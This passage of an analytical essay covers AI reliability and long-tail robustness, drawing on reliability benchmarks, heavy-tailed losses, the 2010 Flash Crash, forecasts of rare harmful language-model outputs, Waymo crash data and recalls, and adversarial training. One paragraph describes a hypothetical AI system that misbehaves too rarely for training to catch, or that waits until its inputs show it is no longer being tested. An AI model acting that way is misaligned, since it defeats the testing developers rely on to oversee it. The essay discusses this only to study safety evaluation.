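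The pattern of errors matters as much as their number. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time. If its errors had been random, it would have answered all 16 tries correctly in about 70 percent of families ($0.978^{16}$). It actually did so in 92.4 percent, because it tended to fail the same few questions every time and answer the rest perfectly. In this it resembles Model B more than Model A. Models can also share a weakness. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but mostly answered the other three correctly.

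Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied agents that browse the web or handle customer requests, using 15 models released over about two years. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions, and introduced technical faults. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. One of their measures of consistency is

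$$C = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. An agent that always fails a task scores as well on it as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores zero.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that predictable failures are easier to manage, because an operator can find the tasks an agent always gets wrong and keep it away from them. That is true when the operator finds those tasks first, but an attacker would also prefer predictable failures, because they are easier to find and exploit. Neither Rabanser and colleagues nor Kelly and colleagues tested deliberate attacks, so neither benchmark measures how the models would perform against someone looking for their weak points.

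Rabanser and colleagues also kept safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent could have an excellent average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. But their separate safety score is still a kind of average. It multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, and a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. If an agent deleted a company's database once in ten thousand tasks, the score would barely change.

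### When average reliability is enough

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that is always right, but consider it irrelevant while models still make mistakes on realistic tasks. Recent results give the objection somewhat more support. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, single-try accuracy rose from 85.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 93.4 percent for its successor, 5.2, and the stricter family score rose from 49.7 to 73.7 percent. Giving models more computation to think with also helped, mostly by making them more consistent, since nearly every model could already solve nearly every family at least once. These general improvements are making failures on simple questions much rarer.

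Whether high average reliability makes a system safe depends on how far the conditions of use can differ from those of testing. Suppose a system fails on a share $\mu$ of inputs in testing, and no input is more than $K$ times as common in use as it was in testing. The failure rate in use is then at most $K\mu$. For example, a system that fails once in a billion test cases should average at most 0.01 failures per million uses if no input becomes more than ten times as common. When only chance decides which inputs arrive, and conditions do not change too much, high enough average reliability amounts to worst-case safety for practical purposes.

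An attacker removes the limit on $K$. Making Welsh messages 200 times as common raises Model B's error rate from 0.5 to 100 percent. Since an attacker can repeat any input that works, the average from testing does not predict the error rate under attack. The model is protected only if no failing input is within the attacker's reach, or if finding one takes more effort than the attacker can put in. The minutes that Redwood's contractors needed for each success roughly measure that effort, and no amount of random testing would have revealed it.

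The attacker may also be the AI system itself. Ziegler and colleagues worry about a future system that misbehaves so rarely that training is unlikely to catch it, or that waits until its inputs show it is no longer being tested. Such a system could pass every one of a billion tests, and its developers would learn almost nothing from the results about what it would do afterwards.

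## Rare extreme events as a reason to put robustness under safety

A system can also fail without an adversary, in situations too unusual to appear in testing. If those situations cause most of the harm, preparing for them looks like safety research even when it barely changes average performance. Hendrycks and colleagues rest much of their case for long-tail robustness on this idea. Whether the case holds depends on the kind of rare event, and people often use the same words for three different kinds.

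### Long tails, heavy-tailed losses and black swans

A postal machine that reads handwritten addresses has a long tail of input types. People write a 7 in thousands of odd ways, each of them rare, and together these cause a steady stream of errors. But each error delays only one letter, and the post office expects bad handwriting.

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few extreme events make up much of the total. A company that insures one city against earthquakes covers a single, familiar type of event. Most earthquakes only crack some plaster, but one may cost more than all the others in a century combined. The insurer knows this and can plan for it. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, uses the term grey swan for a rare, costly event that is consistent with known statistics. Taleb illustrates heavy tails with wealth. If two strangers have $36 million between them, one most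 likely has nearly all of it, whereas two strangers with a combined height of 4.1 meters are probably both very tall.

For Taleb, a black swan is an event that an observer can't expect or model, so whether an event qualifies depends on the observer. A turkey that a farmer has fed every day has no reason to expect its slaughter, but the butcher knows the date. This example involves no long tail of input types, and the loss isn't heavy-tailed either, because it is limited to the turkey's life. Taleb insists that black swans are not about fat tails (his term for heavy tails), which only make them worse.

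Hendrycks and colleagues group odd stop signs with black swans, but they are more careful in their appendix, where they describe the 1987 stock market crash as an extreme event that a few people knew was possible and almost everyone else had not considered. The difference between unusual inputs and extreme or unforeseen events affects how the work should be classified. Collecting more examples of strange handwriting is ordinary product development, while limiting the damage from the worst earthquake, or coping with something nobody has thought of, is much less so.

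### The argument in the 2021 agenda

The case that Hendrycks and colleagues make has four premises:

1. Rare events carry much of the harm.
2. More data does not cover them. Models trained on internet data and huge driving collections still failed on unusual roads.
3. Greater connection between systems will make extreme events more extreme.
4. Companies have little incentive to prepare for events outside past experience.

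They conclude that researchers should work on making systems unusually robust. They say black swans are inevitable and cite a 1998 report on strengthening buildings against earthquakes, though earthquakes are closer to grey swans. They give this problem the middle of three importance ratings, below detecting anomalies and finding hidden functions in models.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 as its main example. According to the paper, automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions, created a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes.

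*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) is an inside account of the official investigation by an adviser at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At about 2:40 p.m., the price of a widely traded contract that tracks the shares of 500 large American companies fell 5 percent in five minutes. It recovered over the next ten, while hundreds of individual shares and funds briefly plunged, some to a penny or less. By the end of the day, prices were back to what Berman called "normal". *Who Else Is to Blame for the Flash Crash* (2015), from Schaeffer's Research, quotes Bloomberg's figure of nearly $1 trillion, so the trillion dollars is about right, but only for a few minutes.

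The investigators traced the fall to a large sale when traders were already nervous. One firm used a program to sell 75,000 of the contracts, worth over $4 billion according to Chilton's *Crash Cart* (2010). WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It therefore sold faster when others traded more. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that within 14 seconds high-speed traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts while buying only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the volume without adding real buyers. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices steadied.

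The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected that the sale made up only 1.3 percent of the day's volume, and less than 9 percent while it was going on. Berman answered that the sale mattered through its effect on other traders. Many firms had their own limits that paused trading in extreme conditions, and the pauses came at different times. Each pause was sensible for the firm that made it, but together they left almost nobody to buy. Orders to buy the contract fell from about 100,000 in the morning to about 1,000. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23 percent at one point, and there was not $25 million of buying in the whole market before the loss reached 36 percent.

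The agenda's leading example of a rare event was also partly a deliberate attack. In 2016 the US futures regulator, the CFTC, announced in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* that Sarao, a trader, had admitted manipulating the market that day. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and they made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders for the contract. The court found that these orders contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers.

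The crash is good evidence that connected systems can make a disturbance worse. It is weaker evidence for making each system more robust, because the firms' caution was part of the problem. It also provides little evidence about machine learning, because the selling program followed a simple fixed rule. Regulators responded by requiring exchanges to pause trading together in any covered stock that moved 10 percent within five minutes, which changed the market but not the trading programs.

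### How much of the harm rare events carry

The premise that rare events carry much of the harm depends on how heavy-tailed the losses are. A common model is the Pareto distribution, under which the probability that a loss $X$ exceeds $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

for any $x$ above the smallest loss, $x_{\min}$. The number $\alpha$ is the tail index, and a lower $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. The worst fraction $p$ of events are those with losses above $x_{\min}\,p^{-1/\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, so that the average loss is finite, their share of the total expected loss is

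$$p^{\,1 - 1/\alpha}$$

| Tail index $\alpha$ | Share of loss from the worst 1% | Share from the worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% |

If engineers eliminate every failure except the worst 1 percent, they remove 95 percent of the harm when $\alpha$ is 3, but only about a third when $\alpha$ is 1.1. Ordinary reliability work therefore does nearly everything that safety requires when $\alpha$ is 3, but not when it is 1.1. The first premise thus holds for only some technologies, and Hendrycks and colleagues support it for AI with examples rather than an estimate of $\alpha$.

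To estimate $\alpha$, researchers would need a record of AI failures that includes the size of each loss. They could then plot the share of failures with losses above each size on logarithmic axes, where Pareto losses form a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. Taleb also suggests tracking the largest loss's share of the total as the record grows. If that share stays large, the tail is heavy.

But the record is least informative when the tail is heaviest. With $\alpha$ at 1.1, losses larger than any in a record of 10,000 failures would account, on average, for about 41 percent of the true expected loss, compared with about 0.2 percent with $\alpha$ at 3. Taleb objects to comparing deaths from Ebola with deaths from falling off ladders because a quiet decade is weak evidence about the next epidemic. A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence about future ones.

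Evidence about how losses arise may be more useful. A translation app's mistakes usually do little damage, and one user's bad translation does not cause another's. If thousands of companies use copies of one model to manage their payments, a single flaw could affect all of them on the same day. AI probably has no single tail index, and the argument from rare events is stronger for the payments model than for the translation app.

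### Whether more data or better models would help

If an odd situation occurs once in ten million examples, a dataset of a billion examples should contain about 100 cases of it. More data therefore does help with a long tail of input types, though slowly. But the same dataset contains no cases of something that has never happened, so the second premise is much stronger for black swans than for odd handwriting.

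A more general model might cope with both, because it could reason about a situation it had never seen. In that case, capabilities research would provide the robustness that the agenda expects from safety research. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even groups of people handled the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 badly, so long-tail robustness has to exceed the human level. This makes the problem look harder, but it also supports their critics, because a system that manages an unprecedented crisis better than any group of experts would be extremely capable by any ordinary standard.

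Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that scale alone will not remove black swans. They claim that some black swans occur in an unchanging world, because people treat a possible event as impossible and overestimate how well it would turn out. This differs from the usual view that such events come from a changing world. The paper's example is Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in 2008. They say the bank's ability to absorb losses stayed the same over its last 72 hours, and only investors' perception of it changed.

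A warehouse manager might save $10 a shift by charging batteries in a corridor. If each shift carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fire that would cost $5 million, the expected cost of fire is $50 a shift, so the practice loses $40 a shift on average. A manager who believes a fire is impossible sees only the $10 saving. A more powerful planning system that relied on the manager's beliefs would make the same mistake and find more ways to use the corridor.

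Lee and colleagues model this with two distortions, one of probabilities and one of values. In their model, the distortions leave the best choice unchanged when a decision has a single step, but distorted probabilities are enough to change it when there are two steps and three possible states. They also show that more experience brings a learner closer to the person's distorted picture of the world, while a gap remains between that picture and the real world. The gap's size depends on how badly people misjudge the values, how many such events there are and how likely they are.

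The result assumes that the misperception stays fixed. A more capable system might notice it, for instance by reading the fire statistics, and tell the manager. Lee and colleagues hope for algorithms that correct such errors. Since Hendrycks and Mazeika count prediction among general capabilities, an algorithm that corrected them well could count as a capabilities advance.

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, use a version of these theorems to argue that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. That version shows that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a distorted picture of the environment that leads to a disastrous plan. Dangerous misperceptions are therefore possible in almost any environment, but the theorem doesn't show that every system has one.

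### Connected systems and company incentives

Connections make losses heavier-tailed when they cause many things to fail together. Taleb explains that insurance works when large total losses come from many separate events rather than a single catastrophe. But connections can also help, since traders who operate across several markets normally keep prices in line, although during the Flash Crash they spread the disturbance from futures to shares. So more connection doesn't always make extremes worse, and the third premise is most plausible where systems react to each other faster than people can intervene.

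A company's owners have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, even ones they can foresee, because they can lose no more than the company is worth. If a firm worth $10 billion caused $200 billion of damage, its owners would lose at most a twentieth of that. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize competition instead. They cite Boeing, which took shortcuts on its 737 MAX to keep up with rivals. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. But a faulty design is a familiar problem for an aircraft manufacturer, so the example suggests that companies may neglect ordinary reliability too. That weakens the critics' claim that industry will always pay for it.

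### Preparing for events nobody has imagined

A benchmark cannot include an event that nobody has imagined, so better performance on known rare cases may not be progress against black swans. Jin and Lee criticize fixed tests for this reason and warn that passing one can create false confidence. They want developers to keep exposing systems to new stresses, in simulation or on a small scale, and check whether the systems improve as a result. They also note that many black swans become merely rare events once people partly understand them.

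Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer, so researchers can create events that are black swans to a model but not to themselves. They can remove every trace of some kind of event from the training data and then test how the model handles it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest simulated environments with random shocks that permanently change what happens next. Such tests measure adaptation to unexpected events, which is closer to the real problem than a list of odd cases. They still leave out events that the researchers wouldn't expect either, and quick adaptation is again hard to separate from general ability.

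Taleb recommends reducing the damage that any large shock would do, rather than trying to predict black swans. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* gives nuclear regulation as a model, because regulators require several layers of defense and do not judge a plant by its expected outcome. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers could justify claims that an AI system is safe, calls black swans a fundamental barrier to showing that every system in a large population will always behave safely. It proposes fault tolerance, in which many systems would have to fail before anything unacceptable happened.

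This approach does not require a more capable model, so it fits the safety label better than work on adaptation does. It does require the systems to fail independently. If three systems each miss a danger 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all three will miss it once in a million cases. But if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three may miss it once in a hundred cases.

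### Forecasting rare failures

Researchers have made more progress on failures that they can describe but that seldom occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, estimated how likely each request was to produce a particular harmful behavior. They then used the riskiest requests in a small test to predict the riskiest in a much larger one. If $Q(n)$ is the probability of the behavior that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds, they found that roughly

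$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest requests. Suppose $Q$ is one in a million for $n = 100$ and one in ten thousand for $n = 1{,}000$. In powers of ten, the exponent has gone from $-6$ to $-4$, shrinking by a third. It shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, so at $n = 100{,}000$ the forecast is about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7 percent. A behavior that seemed negligible in a test of 1,000 requests would then be quite likely to appear in wide use.

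When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across their tests of the single riskiest request, their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but developers can still use such forecasts to anticipate a failure.

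*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a model gives a harmful answer to the same request. The researchers gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it chose the most likely word at each step. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers from it for each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

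To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues sampled from a version of the model they had altered to give harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counted as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the risk of a request by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is little help in predicting the risk of another. But they could use estimates from many requests to predict the average and worst risk on requests they had not tested.

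This kind of forecasting improves safety more than capabilities, since measuring a failure does not make a model more capable. It also weakens the claim that companies will not prepare for failures they have not yet seen, at least for failures they can name. But Jones and colleagues assume that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and both groups need a description of the harmful behavior before they start, so their methods are suited to grey swans. The methods also forecast how often a failure will happen, not how much damage it will do, so even a perfect forecast would leave the tail index of the losses unknown.

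## Self-driving cars and the long tail of road situations

Driving is the standard example of a long tail because developers managed ordinary driving early and then spent years on unusual situations. Google started its self-driving car project, now Waymo, in 2009. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the research organization RAND, reports that Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode through 2015 and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. A trained operator was almost always ready to take over. By then, several companies had announced that they would mass-produce driverless cars before 2020.

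Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but on a tiny scale. Its cars drove 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year, compared with 20.9 million in 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, blame the delay in deploying self-driving cars mainly on safety problems, which they trace to the rarity of dangerous events. They cite a California report from 2021 in which a person had to take over from the automated system only about once every 50,000 miles. A car that can do this has mastered routine driving. But Americans drive more than 90 million miles for each road death, so 50,000 miles without a takeover reveal very little about how the car would handle the situations that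 kill people.

The 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues uses stop signs to illustrate these situations. Some signs are hidden or tilted, and drivers should ignore others because a traffic officer is holding them upside down or because they are attached to an open gate or a raised toll-booth arm. A car that recognizes every red octagon will still get these wrong unless it can also determine what the sign is for. The agenda also lists signs on the side of a bus as ones to ignore, but drivers must obey the stop sign that swings out from the side of a stopped American school bus. Hendrycks adds other odd scenes, such as an ambulance in front of a green light and a pedestrian who is only a reflection. Waymo says its fleet now drives over 4 million miles a week, so it will encounter a scene that comes up once in a million miles about four times a week.

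### How many miles would prove a car safe

Suppose a fleet has driven $n$ miles without a death. If the true death rate is $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of such a clean record is about $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

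Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock put the American death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need

$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure the rate to within 20 percent, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. And if engineers change the software along the way, it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count.

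Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million. But its headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers on deaths alone. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, which by the rule of three rules out only rates above 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles with no fatal crashes.

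Injuries and minor crashes are common enough to measure after a few million miles. Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that most of the evidence about them can come only from a large fleet in service. A company therefore has to sell the product before it can prove that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events are also hard to learn from, even when the data contain them. During training, a learning algorithm uses examples to estimate which small changes to a neural network would improve its performance. Liu and Feng point out that nearly all driving examples contain nothing dangerous. These examples provide almost no information about safety but still add noise to the estimate.

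Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that do carry information about safety. Engineers could feed every example into the estimate, or they could set the contribution of the ordinary ones to zero. Both estimates are correct on average. If ordinary examples are as noisy as dangerous ones, Liu and Feng show that the variances satisfy

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \geq \frac{1}{\rho}\,\sigma^2_{\text{rare only}}$$

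If $\rho$ is one in a million, engineers who use all the driving data need at least a million times as many examples to get an estimate as precise as they would get from the rare events alone. This problem is known as the curse of rarity. It strengthens the agenda's claim that huge collections of driving data are not enough, because engineers could record thousands of near-collisions and still learn little from them if they are mixed in with billions of uneventful miles.

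One remedy is to train only on the dangerous examples, but someone has to pick them out. Liu and Feng say crashes are not enough, because the system also needs near misses to learn from what worked. Most of a crash recording may also be useless, because nothing was wrong until the last few seconds.

Simulation lets engineers make dangerous events common. Suppose that on real roads, a driver swerves into the next lane without warning once in a million miles. A simulator can make this happen every hundred miles and count each resulting crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. Angell and colleagues used the same kind of correction for harmful answers from language models. However, when a simulator changes the behavior of many road users at once, the corrections for each one are multiplied together, and a few runs can dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng say that most methods of this kind could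 therefore handle only short scenes with few other vehicles.

*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator meant to reproduce whole traffic environments. The paper tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, a driving program, in about 6,000 episodes and estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The program had perfect information about its surroundings, so poor vision cannot explain the result. But the estimate compares simulated crashes with real ones, so it depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are. If they swerve more often than real people do, the program will look worse than it is.

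### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The best independent comparison so far is the IIHS study, a preprint released in July 2026. Until a rule change in June 2025, self-driving companies had to report even trivial bumps to the government, while human drivers often report nothing. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 159 crashes, including doubtful cases. Waymos with no human driver were involved in 64 of the 159.

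Waymo publishes its own comparison, with more recent data and more than five times the mileage. It reports about 183 crashes with an injury, compared with an estimated 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance, and 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58. With only three such serious crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, accounting for chance alone. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it releases the underlying data, and its researchers used similar methods in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries.

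| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues: crashes worth reporting to police | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (95% interval: 60–75%) |
| Waymo: crashes with any injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Waymo: crashes with a serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

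The human benchmarks are less certain than they appear in the table. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also counts less severe injuries in its own crashes, which offsets some of the difference. The two methods give nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, 82 and 81 percent. Part of this reduction is unrelated to driving skill, since nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had no occupants who could be injured.

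Insurance claims support the same conclusion and avoid the problem of unreported crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo. The study found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than among drivers of the newest cars.

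Self-driving cars do best where people fail through inattention or misjudgment. Waymo's data show 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, against an expected 72. Rear-end crashes fell less, to 88 against an expected 169, and in most of the rear-end crashes in the IIHS sample, the Waymo was hit from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers driverless cars from all companies and finds that in the more serious rear-end crashes, they hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them.

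There is still too little data on some outcomes. The IIHS sample contained only three crashes with cyclists, so the true rate could be from 0.4 to 3.7 times the human rate. The mileage figures all come from Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing, and the IIHS study left out freeways. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

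### Recent failures in unusual situations

While these crash rates were falling below the human level, Waymo's cars were mishandling some rare situations. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a Waymo that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus on September 22, 2025, and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop sign. In an email to Waymo, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 documented cases in Austin of Waymos passing stopped school buses. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December through a software update. The recall covered software from the August 20 release up to the November 5 release, which suggests that an earlier update had introduced the fault.

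The update does not seem to have solved the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board is examining further incidents that occurred in Austin the following January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA said most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

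Other failures came at least partly from how the car responded to a hazard it had detected. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo detected a flooded stretch of road that might have been impassable, slowed down and kept going, as Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

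The failures on freeways involved several cars at once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five incidents on April 19 in which Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either not recognized the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway service, updated the software, and began resuming service on June 25.

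That November, California barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that, according to the state, three cars had entered construction zones and another had tried to pass a police car that was holding back traffic. Waymo then announced two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for places where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, some of which had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. The 2021 agenda's example of a traffic officer with an upside-down stop sign was a reasonable guess at what would still be difficult for self-driving cars five years later.

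These failures support the agenda's claim that more data does not cover the long tail, since Waymo had driven well over 200 million miles before the last of them. They give weaker support to the claim that rare events cause much of the harm. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus or closed-lane problems, so these problems do not appear in its crash rates. Driving has a long tail of input types, but a car crash usually harms only a few people. Shared software could make the losses heavier-tailed, because many cars can repeat the same mistake, such as misreading a row of cones, while human drivers err more independently. Seven Waymos made related mistakes in a single day.

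The record on incentives is also mixed. Teoh and colleagues say that two crashes were enough to shut down whole programs. In one, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In the other, a car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. That risk gives companies a powerful reason to work on rare situations, even without help from safety researchers. Still, Waymo issued recalls over school buses, floods and construction zones only after its cars had mishandled them on public roads.

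### Safer cars and more cars

People who count long-tail robustness as safety research can cite the 68 percent reduction in crashes per mile. The same engineering work also allowed Waymo to remove the human driver, and a robotaxi that needs a paid driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi. Critics of the safety label can therefore cite Waymo's sales. eWeek reports that the company went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025.

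Whether the growth in driving cancels out a lower crash rate depends on what people would otherwise have done. Suppose engineers cut a fleet's crash rate from 2 to 1 per million miles while the fleet grows from 10 to 50 million miles a year. The fleet's crashes rise from 20 to 50 a year. But if human drivers would have covered the other 40 million miles at 4 crashes per million, total crashes over the same 50 million miles fall from 180 to 50.

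| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robot miles | 10 million | 50 million |
| Robot crashes | 20 | 50 |
| Human miles | 40 million | 0 |
| Human crashes | 160 | 0 |
| Total crashes | 180 | 50 |

In this example, robot crashes rise by 150 percent while total crashes fall by 72 percent. A newspaper that counted only the robot crashes would report that the technology was becoming more dangerous. The example assumes that the fleet grows and doesn't show whether the improvement caused that growth.

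The result changes if some of the new robot miles do not replace human driving. Some passengers would have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, and the cars also drive empty between trips. If a share $s$ of the additional 40 million miles replaces human driving, the relevant total before the expansion is $20 + 160s$, and the total afterwards is still 50. The expansion therefore causes more crashes than it prevents if $s$ is below about 19 percent. At the rates Teoh and colleagues measured, an additional robot mile reduces crashes only if it replaces at least 0.32 of a human mile, on average. They warn that the added traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit of robotaxis.

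This offset exists only because human drivers already crash so often. If the human crash rate in the example were zero, only the rise from 20 to 50 would remain. Many of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers have no such human risk to replace. A language model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, for instance, does not replace amateurs who were already succeeding at some known rate.

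## What robustness training does to ordinary accuracy

Work on rare road scenes made Waymo's cars better products, but training an image classifier to resist deliberate attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Hendrycks and Mazeika relied partly on that loss when they judged that adversarial training improves the balance between safety and capabilities. If the loss is unavoidable, critics can hardly call the method capabilities research in disguise. But if the loss comes from flaws in current methods, or if researchers can raise accuracy by using attacks differently, the classification could change.

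Researchers measure the loss with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on ordinary inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on the same inputs under attack.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training looks for the model weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts, with the lowest adversarial risk:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta), y)\Big]$$

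The inner part searches for the most damaging change $\delta$ to each input, and the outer part updates the model to withstand it. For photographs, $S$ often contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon = 8/255$ of the full brightness range. A typical round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Calculate, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the model's loss.
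3. Move every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, and pull back any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ in total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often seven or ten times.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, then start on the next batch.

In symbols, one pass through steps 2 and 3 is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_S\Big(\delta_t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \, \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

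where $\nabla_\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the change and $\Pi_S$ pulls the result back inside the limit.

This search may miss the worst change. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it nearly always ended at a similar loss. That suggests much worse changes are hard to find with this kind of search, though they may still exist.

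The search also takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the compute for a training step with a ten-step search at nine times that of an ordinary step. The model may also need to be larger. When Madry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks learned to give the same answer to every image, even though ordinary training could make networks of that size accurate.

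### A proof that some data force a trade-off

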